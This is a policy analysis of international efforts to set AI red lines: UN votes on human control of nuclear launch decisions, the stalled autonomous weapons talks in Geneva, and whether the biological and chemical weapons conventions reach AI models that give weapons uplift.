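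The vote on a companion resolution on military AI suggests that the French and British objection was fairly specific. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those opposed. France, Britain, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. These five governments seem willing to discuss AI in war at the UN, but less willing to let the Assembly set terms for their nuclear forces.

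Russia reportedly wants to keep its freedom of action, which is consistent with both its votes. China had already accepted human control over the launch decision, so its abstention probably concerned the wider scope of the text or the request for published doctrines. India may have had a further difficulty, because the request is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which means only the P5 in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

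Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, stated India's position in the disarmament debate on 19 October 2026. He said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Tewari also offered to turn India's policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal commitment. Since 1998, India has promoted a resolution on the danger of weapons on hair-trigger alert. These older proposals bear on AI because a state that does not plan to fire first or at short notice has less use for a machine that decides quickly.

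Japan abstained because it wanted the text to better balance AI's risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the drafters had neglected what makes human control different in the nuclear field and could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also objected to wording that seemed to confuse ordinary digital failures with dangers particular to AI. Egypt also voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up a considerable part of the original draft's ambition while the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". Mexico's concessions helped win over Switzerland but not any of the states whose conduct the resolution concerns.

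### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

The treaty's five-yearly review conference, which met in New York in April and May 2026, was the natural place for the parties to develop the common understandings the Assembly had asked for. It ended on 22 May without an agreed final document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had, so the parties produced no agreed position on AI in NC3. A Japanese-led resolution that the First Committee adopted in October refers to the failure to agree on a final document, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

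The failure is weak evidence that the nuclear powers disagree about AI. When Russia blocked the 2022 document, it objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, but the rest of the text, most of it uncontroversial by then, was lost as well. An unrelated dispute could block a red line on launch decisions in the same way at any conference. If the usual schedule holds, the next conference will be in 2031.

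### The six tests

The rule must bind nine governments whichever forum is used, so the result of the first test is the same for every forum. The forums differ on the other five tests.

| Test | P5 consultations | Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Five of the nine | The same five, with nearly all non-nuclear states | All nine |
| Decision | Agreement of all five | Consensus among all parties | Majority vote, not binding |
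| Mandate and expertise | Nuclear doctrine; officials with access to those who run NC3 | Nuclear weapons and energy; mainly diplomats | Any subject; most members have no NC3 |
| Checking | Private exchanges | National reports; inspectors cover civilian nuclear material | Voluntary reports |
| Time | No joint pledge four years after the first national ones | One chance every five years | Two months from draft to vote, with no duty at the end |

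The P5 has the best mandate and expertise, and each of its members has the means to put AI into launch decisions, but it excludes the other four nuclear powers. If all five members kept a pledge perfectly and each of the other four complied with probability 0.95, independently, the chance that all nine complied would be 0.81. Under the same assumptions, a deal among only the three leaders who met in Shenzhen would leave out six nuclear powers, and the chance would be about 0.74.

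The four nuclear powers outside the P5 may also be more tempted to automate launch decisions. A missile can travel between India and Pakistan in under ten minutes, which leaves much less time for human judgement than an intercontinental attack does. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. This may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire, but it shows why a government that fears losing its leaders might want a machine that can launch without them.

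India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are unlikely to join the P5, whose special status India and Pakistan have always rejected. Those two could still make the same pledge to each other. They already notify each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, so they have a channel for limited promises about nuclear risk. Israel is harder to include in any agreement because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish rules for launching them. North Korea would probably have to make such a promise as part of broader talks with Washington or Beijing.

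### Checking a pledge, and what it would forbid

A foreign government could not easily verify that a human still makes the launch decision. Satellites can count missile silos but, as Pravda.Ru notes, cannot monitor software. Inspectors inside a command centre would learn only which program was running that day, since technicians could replace it after they left. Nuclear powers are unlikely to admit inspectors anyway, because an outsider who understands a command system may also learn how to disable it.

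Physical barriers would be easier to demonstrate. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to isolate launch systems from any network that runs analytical AI, to pass intelligence to command centres through one-way links with a human operator, and to require two people with mechanical keys. A state could show others a type of lock without letting them into a command centre. This would prove that the lock works, but the others would still have to trust that every launcher had one.

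Verification matters less if nobody wants to break the rule, and leaders have a strong personal reason to keep launch authority. A machine that could start a nuclear war without them would take away their most important power. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack on its leadership. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to make retaliation possible after such an attack. By most accounts, sensors would detect the strikes, but a small crew in a bunker would still decide whether to launch. A government could remove such a crew in secret.

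No government has announced a plan to give AI launch authority, so a pledge against it would not require any known programme to stop. The pledge could still be useful because governments can accept it with little sacrifice today, before faster missiles or a rival's automation make machine decisions look attractive, and because it would help legislators and officers resist later proposals. In a defence act of December 2024, the US Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

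Governments could cite a launch pledge as proof that they had dealt with AI in NC3 while they built it into warning and advice. A stricter rule would cover those earlier steps too. It might require two independent kinds of sensor evidence, one of them assessed without AI, and forbid states to raise their alert level on a model's assessment alone. This rule would limit work that armed forces probably want to do, and it would be at least as hard for other states to check as the launch pledge. The P5 could agree on the narrow pledge more easily because it would restrict them so little.

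### The case for a universal rule

States without nuclear weapons argue that they have a right to take part because fallout and the collapse of trade would reach them even if they had no quarrel with either side. The P5 talks are closed to them, and the participants have an interest in defining human control loosely. After the Shenzhen summit, Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, commented that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". He was discussing the leaders' attack on international courts, but Egypt's complaint about the vote on AI has much the same basis. The General Assembly is also the only one of the three forums in the table that includes all nine nuclear-armed states.

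The nuclear powers can reply that the other 118 votes do not change how they run their command centres. The Assembly cannot bind them, and most of its members have never operated the systems the resolution describes. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, likewise finds the resolution limited by great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. A universal text that the nuclear powers reject may even make them less willing to repeat their existing promises in public.

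This reply is convincing about who must adopt the rule, but it is a weaker reason to keep the Assembly out, because the great powers have had the subject to themselves since 2022 and have produced one bilateral sentence. The Assembly's request for published doctrines may be more useful than its demand for control over all of NC3. Any government can publish its doctrine without waiting for a rival, and people at home and abroad could then criticize it. India's statement in October was a start because it publicly affirmed the principle. A published doctrine would go further if it set out who must approve a launch and what the software may do before that person is asked.

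## Why have the autonomous weapons talks produced no treaty?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other candidate for an AI red line. Talks began in 2014, and in November 2026 the participants agreed to continue until 2028 without deciding whether the outcome will be legally binding. Their forum works by consensus, and campaigners blame that rule for the lack of a treaty. But the countries that objected might have refused to be bound in any forum.

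Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving that strike. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot still chooses the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restricts the rest. Cordula Droege, an ICRC official, called this a treaty of "red lines", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

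### The convention and its veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. The convention contains mostly general provisions. The limits on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in protocols, and each state chooses which to accept. The 128 parties, which include all five permanent members of the Security Council, decide by consensus and have no inspectors.

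The consensus rule has not always prevented a ban. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons had become common in any army. The United States had just given up its own plans for them, and it eventually accepted the protocol, as did Russia and China. The parties added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. But in 2006, after five years of work, they failed to agree on a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines, according to a United Nations record.

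Three informal meetings of experts discussed autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016, before the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The objectors have changed somewhat over the years. *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (Busby and Cuthbertson, 2018) listed the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia as objectors. At the 2021 review conference, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel opposed any binding restrictions, and the parties agreed only to keep talking (Fortune, 2021). In 2023 the parties told the experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2026.

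By then Russia was also disputing who could take part. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) describes how Russia objected to letting observers, including the ICRC and campaign groups, speak in formal sessions of that year's annual meeting. The 2024 meeting was held informally for the same reason (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In 2025 the delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

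The experts nonetheless adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with elements of a possible instrument but no decision on its legal nature. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, says that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike. That check is close to the centre of what campaigners mean by human control, so removing it to reach consensus was a major concession.

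### Geneva, November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules, and wanted a treaty within a year. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

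On the first day Russia objected to observers, including the European Union, taking part, and the conference could not adopt an agenda. Delegates spent much of the week in closed informal talks. On Thursday, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, Russia demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. Egypt, which has never ratified the convention, protested loudly on the last day because the talks had shut out several non-parties.

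The four states that matter most differed more in their positions than the phrase "military powers" suggests. The votes in the table, reported in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, are from October 2026, when the General Assembly's First Committee considered a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons.

| State | Vote in October | Position in Geneva |
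|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Led the opposition; says existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons |
| United States | Against | Proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, then sought a compromise |
| Israel | Against | Opposed binding rules |
| China | Abstained | Open to a new protocol |

Russia's conduct was consistent with its stated policy. In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the expert group the "best forum" because it balances humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and decides by consensus. A government that wants no new rules has reason to prefer a forum where nobody can outvote it. China's position is harder to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that Beijing maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China risks little by supporting a protocol while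 another state is blocking it, and it would keep a veto over the wording.

Accounts of the week disagree about how isolated Russia was. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. In the same report, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent". ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, retelling a Guardian report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also argued for a non-binding agreement. France, however, at one stage promoted a hybrid of binding and non-binding provisions.

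The conference ended on 21 November. An earlier draft would have launched negotiations towards a "framework protocol", which would restate existing humanitarian law and perhaps add rules later. Under the mandate the parties adopted instead, experts must "elaborate" an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028. It will cover how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The experts will recommend its legal form in 2028. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the text could be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

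Thöni called this a great achievement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complaining that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks. The mandate's wording partly supports both of them. The experts previously had to prepare elements for an instrument, and now they have to write one. But they need Russia's agreement to every sentence, and a weak non-binding declaration would fulfil the mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that the mandate does not expressly mention negotiations, although she expects intensive ones.

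### The votes in New York

Large majorities in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, have supported action every year since 2023. That year, 164 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, and 161 voted for another in 2024. In 2025, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties in Resolution 80/57 to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 text, which called for negotiations outright, received 163 votes in the committee. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained.

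These totals overstate support for a treaty. In Geneva about 100 countries backed binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Part of the gap exists because more than 60 UN members do not belong to the convention. Another part probably exists because a vote commits a government to little. It can vote for negotiations on "an instrument" and then argue that the instrument should not bind it.

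Governments have also changed position while the forum stayed the same. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but was among the five opponents by 2026. India voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among those five. In 2021 Germany's new coalition government was committed to a binding international ban, as News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported, but five years later Germany argued for a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian.

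### Three ways round a veto

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW, as others have done before.

**The Ottawa landmine treaty** grew out of frustration with the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return the following year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated the text outside the UN, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and refused the exceptions the United States wanted, including one for Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

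The states that went ahead got a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. More than 160 states joined, the parties destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them almost stopped. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. Their absence mattered much more after Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines there on a large scale. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

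**The Oslo cluster munitions treaty** began after the CCW's 2006 conference declined to start negotiations on a ban. Norway invited interested states to Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a text in Dublin 15 months later. Britain had hoped to keep some of its cluster munitions, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to give them up in the final days of negotiation. The parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by the end of 2023. The treaty also put pressure on companies in countries that had not joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them.

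The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in 2025. The big producers tried to agree on a weaker protocol within the CCW that would have permitted newer cluster munitions, but supporters of the ban used the consensus rule to block it in 2011. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise block a weak text in 2028, but then there would be no text at all.

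Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports, instead turned to a General Assembly vote when consensus failed. The Assembly had convened a UN conference that had to decide by consensus. That conference failed in July 2012, after the United States asked for more time, and another failed in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Within a week, supporters had taken the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it with more than 150 votes in favour and 3 against.

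The large exporters had less reason to reject the text because they had helped to draft it. The United States signed in 2013 and China joined in 2020. But supporters had made concessions, notably weaker rules on ammunition, to win a consensus they never got. The United States never ratified the treaty and disowned its signature in 2019, and Russia did not join.

### Would a breakaway treaty work this time?

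Diplomats told A News in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if it covered only states that do not make autonomous weapons. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties were more useful than that objection suggests, because they also changed the behaviour of arms companies and some producers. But the objection is stronger for autonomous weapons, for three reasons.

Middle-ranking military powers are less willing to accept a binding treaty on autonomous weapons than they were on landmines and cluster munitions. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined the Ottawa and Oslo treaties banning those weapons, but the Guardian reported that all four preferred a non-binding agreement in the Geneva talks. If a treaty opened for signature next year, they might stay out along with the great powers, unless some changed their minds late, as Britain did in the Dublin negotiations on cluster munitions.

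Violations would also be hard to prove. A mine in a field is proof that somebody laid it, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a pilot chose the target. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an attack. A state that denied a violation would therefore be hard to shame. A software update could also turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one, or the reverse.

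Military value is also a bigger obstacle than it was for landmines and cluster munitions. Many armies could do without those weapons when they gave them up, though some later regretted it. Autonomy is becoming more useful, especially where jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Governments under attack will be reluctant to promise that their drones will stop working when they lose that link.

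A smaller treaty could still slow the spread of these weapons. Its parties could forbid their companies to make or sell them, which would reduce the danger, raised by the UN human rights office, that armed groups and criminals will obtain them. The treaty would also define what human control requires, and courts and armed forces elsewhere might borrow the definition. These benefits depend heavily on which states with large arms or electronics industries join.

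### How far the forum is to blame

The consensus rule largely explains why no binding text exists. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty at the conference. A two-thirds vote would have needed 86 of the 128 parties, so it would probably have opened negotiations if nearly all of those countries were parties. A two-thirds rule would also have prevented Russia from holding up the agenda for days with an argument about observers.

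The consensus rule does not explain why the United States, Russia and Israel oppose being bound. They also voted against negotiations in the General Assembly, where their votes could not stop the resolution. The ban on blinding lasers also suggests that the rule alone does not explain the lack of a treaty, since these powers accepted that ban under the same rule when they had little wish to use the weapon. The proposed pledge on nuclear launch decisions would likewise restrict something they have little wish to do. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies are already buying and using them.

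The forum may also have let reluctant but persuadable states avoid a public choice. As long as Russia was blocking a binding mandate, Britain or Japan did not have to block it themselves. A majority vote would have made each of them take a side, and Britain's reversal over cluster munitions shows that a government can change its position when negotiations are about to succeed without it. Nobody can say how many states would have done so on autonomous weapons, because supporters have never tried to negotiate a treaty on them in another forum.

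Supporters of a treaty now have a reason to prepare an alternative. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in Geneva that the Oslo process shows states can agree a treaty in 15 months. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible venue, and some observers and former military officials also think states should consider a process outside the CCW. The closest model is the Arms Trade Treaty. Supporters could take part in the experts' drafting until 2028 and, if one or two states then refused a binding protocol, put the draft to a vote in the General Assembly. The threat of a vote might make objectors more flexible. But supporters would have to decide in advance which concessions to refuse in Geneva, or they could end up with a text that is too weak to be worth adopting and that Russia still rejects.

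## Do the biological and chemical weapons treaties already forbid AI help with weapons?

Governments adopted complete bans on biological and chemical weapons decades ago, and nearly every country has joined both treaties. The bans apply whether or not a weapon maker uses AI, and they forbid many kinds of deliberate help to others. But they are poorly suited to the case that worries campaigners most, in which a company releases a general-purpose model and a stranger uses it to make a weapon. In that case, the company's home government has probably broken neither treaty, unless it ignored precautions that it could reasonably have required.

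### Bans on a purpose

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) contains similar promises. Article II defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has only types and quantities that suit that purpose.

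Lawyers call this drafting method the general purpose criterion. Under it, the same substance can be legal for one purpose and a weapon for another. A waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine, but a soldier who packs chlorine into a bomb has made a chemical weapon. The CWC's lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what parties must declare and what inspectors visit. The Novichok nerve agents were already illegal as weapons when the parties added them to the schedules in 2019, after the poisoning in Salisbury.

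The criterion works well for AI in one respect. The BWC covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban applies to a virus designed by software as much as to a natural one, and nobody has to add the new virus to a list. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the BWC's working group, told delegates in August 2026 that AI had reportedly designed viruses not seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

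The criterion does not cover the AI model itself, because a model is neither an agent nor a chemical. Article I of the BWC also covers equipment, but only equipment designed to use agents for hostile purposes, which does not describe a chatbot. Parties could extend the criterion by analogy and ban any model held for a hostile purpose. That would cover a model that an army had trained to design toxins, but not commercial products, because their makers intend them for students, programmers and drug companies.

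The treaties' limits on types and quantities offer a better analogy. A laboratory may keep enough nerve agent to test protective clothing, but not enough to fill artillery shells. Similarly, a developer could justify giving detailed help with a dangerous pathogen to a vaccine institute, but hardly to anonymous users everywhere. Neither treaty contains such a rule for models, and the parties would have to decide what level of help needs a justification.

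### What counts as assistance

Article III of the BWC, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, bars parties from transferring agents, weapons or equipment "to any recipient whatsoever". It also bars them from acting to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to acquire these items, but the only recipients of help it names are states, groups of states and international organisations. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises this second ban as covering assistance to "anyone", which is wider than the treaty's wording.

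Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bans transfers to anyone, including terrorists, but only of material things. Its ban on assistance covers advice but, read literally, not advice to terrorists. Review conferences have since declared that Article III covers recipients below the level of the state. This confirms that the ban on transfers covers terrorists, and parties could argue that the ban on assistance does too.

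The CWC leaves less room for argument. Under Article I(1)(d), parties promise never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. "Anyone" includes private individuals, and "in any way" is broad enough to cover advice from a chatbot.

However, both assistance clauses bind governments. Under the general law of state responsibility, a private company's acts count as the state's only in limited circumstances, for example if the government directed them. When an American or Chinese company releases a model, its government ordinarily has not assisted anyone. That would change if a government laboratory released the model, or if officials told the company to release it.

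It is also unclear whether a government can "assist" by accident. "Encourage" and "induce" both describe deliberate acts, which suggests that "assist" does too. If accidental help counted, a state would be in breach whenever a poisoner consulted a textbook from a public university. But if assistance required wanting the weapon made, a government could release a model that it knew would help a particular group of poisoners and still claim innocence. A test of whether the government knew it was helping to make a weapon avoids both results. Under that test, a general warning that some unknown user might misuse a model would probably not be enough to put the government in breach.

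A government's duty to control what others do is the stronger basis for a claim against it. Article VII of the CWC requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime. Since the treaty forbids assistance, a company that knowingly helped someone abroad carry out a chemical attack should be committing a crime at home. But criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, so the careless release of an AI model would often not be a crime.

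Article IV of the BWC goes further in one way, because parties must "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons, and prevention requires more than punishing people afterwards. But a state doesn't have to guarantee that nobody develops one. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, and that a state breaches this duty only if genocide occurs. If courts read Article IV the same way, a government that ignored good evidence that a model gave dangerous help would breach it if somebody then used that help to develop a weapon.

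Article IV also covers only weapons developed on a state's own territory or under its jurisdiction or control. If a California company's model helps someone in another country develop a weapon, the duty to prevent it falls mainly on that country, whose government may have no power over the company.

| What happens | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| A government uses a model to design a weapon | Breach of Article I | Breach of Article I |
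| A government uses its own model to advise a terrorist group | Not clearly within the words of Article III | Breach of Article I(1)(d) |
| A company knowingly helps a foreign customer, and no law at home forbids it | Probably no breach by the home state | Breach of Article VII by the home state |
| A company releases a general model that helps a stranger | Possible breach of Article IV, if the stranger is under the home state's jurisdiction and the state ignored reasonable precautions | Probably no breach |

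The Global Call's red line on weapons uplift corresponds to the last row, where the treaties are weakest. The BWC is also weaker than the CWC on deliberate help.

### How much help models give

Which precautions are reasonable depends on how much uplift a model gives. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the best-designed test so far of uplift in biology. In summer 2025, they recruited 153 novices and gave them harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and 76 to use only the internet.

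Only four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) finished the main sequence of tasks. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model users and 55.3% of the others succeeded. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from the models lowering the chance of success to more than doubling it.

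The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few participants succeeded that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, and developers have since released much more capable models.

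Tests of planning have produced larger effects. In 2025 Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using its model Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Writing a plan does not require manual skill or weeks of practice, which may explain much of the difference from the laboratory result.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Readers cannot easily check either claim because Anthropic chose the threshold and assessed its own model. If well-resourced attackers would have succeeded anyway, helping them may matter less than helping novices.

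The statement still has a legal use. The duty to prevent depends on what a government knows, and a government can hardly say it didn't know about a finding that one of its companies has published. If it then required no safeguards, it would be in a worse legal position than if it had never heard of the risk.

There is less evidence for chemical weapons. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the chemical treaty, describes a much-cited experiment from 2022. Researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. But nobody made the molecules, and a shortage of poisons has never held back would-be poisoners. Producing a poison safely and spreading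 it are harder than finding one.

The advisers pay as much attention to automated laboratories. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. A RAND paper the advisers cite identified 15 organisations that offer this service. A customer who combined a cloud laboratory with AI planning tools might never buy or touch an ingredient. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity.

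### An inspectorate and an office of four

The OPCW has about 500 staff. Its inspectors visit chemical plants around the world and have confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that parties declared, a job that ended in the United States in 2023. Its advisers have followed AI for more than a decade. The working group that wrote the March 2026 report had 15 members from 14 countries. The European Union and the United States funded the group's work, and China hosted one of its meetings in Shanghai, so both leading AI powers gave it practical support.

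The group made 16 recommendations, many of which concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as processing governments' declarations or training inspectors. Others are closer to a red line, such as the proposals that the OPCW keep a list of companies selling AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying particular attention to tools anyone can use without verification, and help national authorities recognise misuse. The advisers also discuss steps vendors could take, such as verifying users' identities, blocking dangerous requests and testing models before release.

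None of the 16 recommendations proposes a new prohibition or defines "assist". The advisers are mainly scientists, and interpreting the treaty is the parties' job. The OPCW's powers are also narrower than its expertise. Parties must declare chemicals and plants, and inspectors may visit those plants, but the CWC does not entitle inspectors to examine AI models.

The BWC has no inspectors, only an Implementation Support Unit with three permanent staff and a fourth whose post runs until 2027. Complaints to the Security Council have not made up for this. When Russia complained in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, the Council rejected its request for an investigation, and only China voted with Russia. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining the BWC, and no treaty procedure exposed it.

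The parties therefore rely on outsiders to tell them what AI can do. UNODA listed a briefing at their August 2026 session by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to the event description, frontier AI was starting to lower the planning and hands-on knowledge barriers to misuse. A Geneva think tank organised the 45-minute event, which was separate from the formal negotiations.

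Gaps in membership are a smaller problem. The United States, China and the European countries with large AI developers belong to both treaties. Israel, which has a sizeable AI industry, has ratified neither.

### The working group and the American proposal

In the 1990s the BWC's parties began negotiating a protocol on inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. The parties did not return to verification until 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus.

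In September 2025 President Trump seemed to reverse the American position when he told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He was proposing to use AI to check compliance with the treaty, not to limit what AI may help people do. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to stop analysing the details and use the political opening.

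They had few details to analyse. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the White House published no plan, and American diplomats submitted no working paper to the group's December session. Officials presented the idea at a lunchtime event on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not raise verification until his last paragraph, and he did not connect it with AI.

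In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event on AI tools for carrying out the convention. CBW Events reports that in negotiations that week, the American delegation questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures. A year after the speech, the United States was promoting useful software but had not put forward a verification system.

The working group has come close to a result several times. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which lasted a single day. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, by the end of the August session. That figure overstates their progress, because the remaining text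 includes their oldest disputes, such as whether importing countries may challenge refusals of export licences. A United Nations transcript shows that on the last afternoon a paragraph on the planned scientific body stalled partly over the words "by consensus", and Russia insisted that the whole paragraph stay open.

The draft in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would still improve the BWC's capacity to deal with AI by raising the support unit to seven staff and creating a mechanism to advise the parties on science and technology. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, proposed in UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026) that the mechanism take AI and the life sciences as its first theme, because developers update models in weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. The draft would also refer verification to another working group, which would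 report to the review conference after next, in 2032.

The parties scheduled the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026 and planned to choose dates the following week for the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Some delegates have begun to discuss moving to another forum, possibly the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The protocol would be a poor fit for a rule on AI help, since it bans only using biological and chemical weapons, not making them.

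### Three ways to extend the treaties

To close the gap for AI, the parties could agree on how to interpret the existing text, accept new duties to regulate at home, or amend the treaties.

| Instrument | How BWC parties would adopt it | How CWC parties would adopt it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interpretation | Consensus at a review conference | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that fails | No new duty, but guides how all who agreed must read the old ones |
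| National duties | Same | Same | Political commitment until each country passes laws |
| Amendment | Acceptance by a majority of parties | A majority of all parties with no vote against, then ratification by all who voted for it | Legally binding; under the BWC, only on those that accept it |

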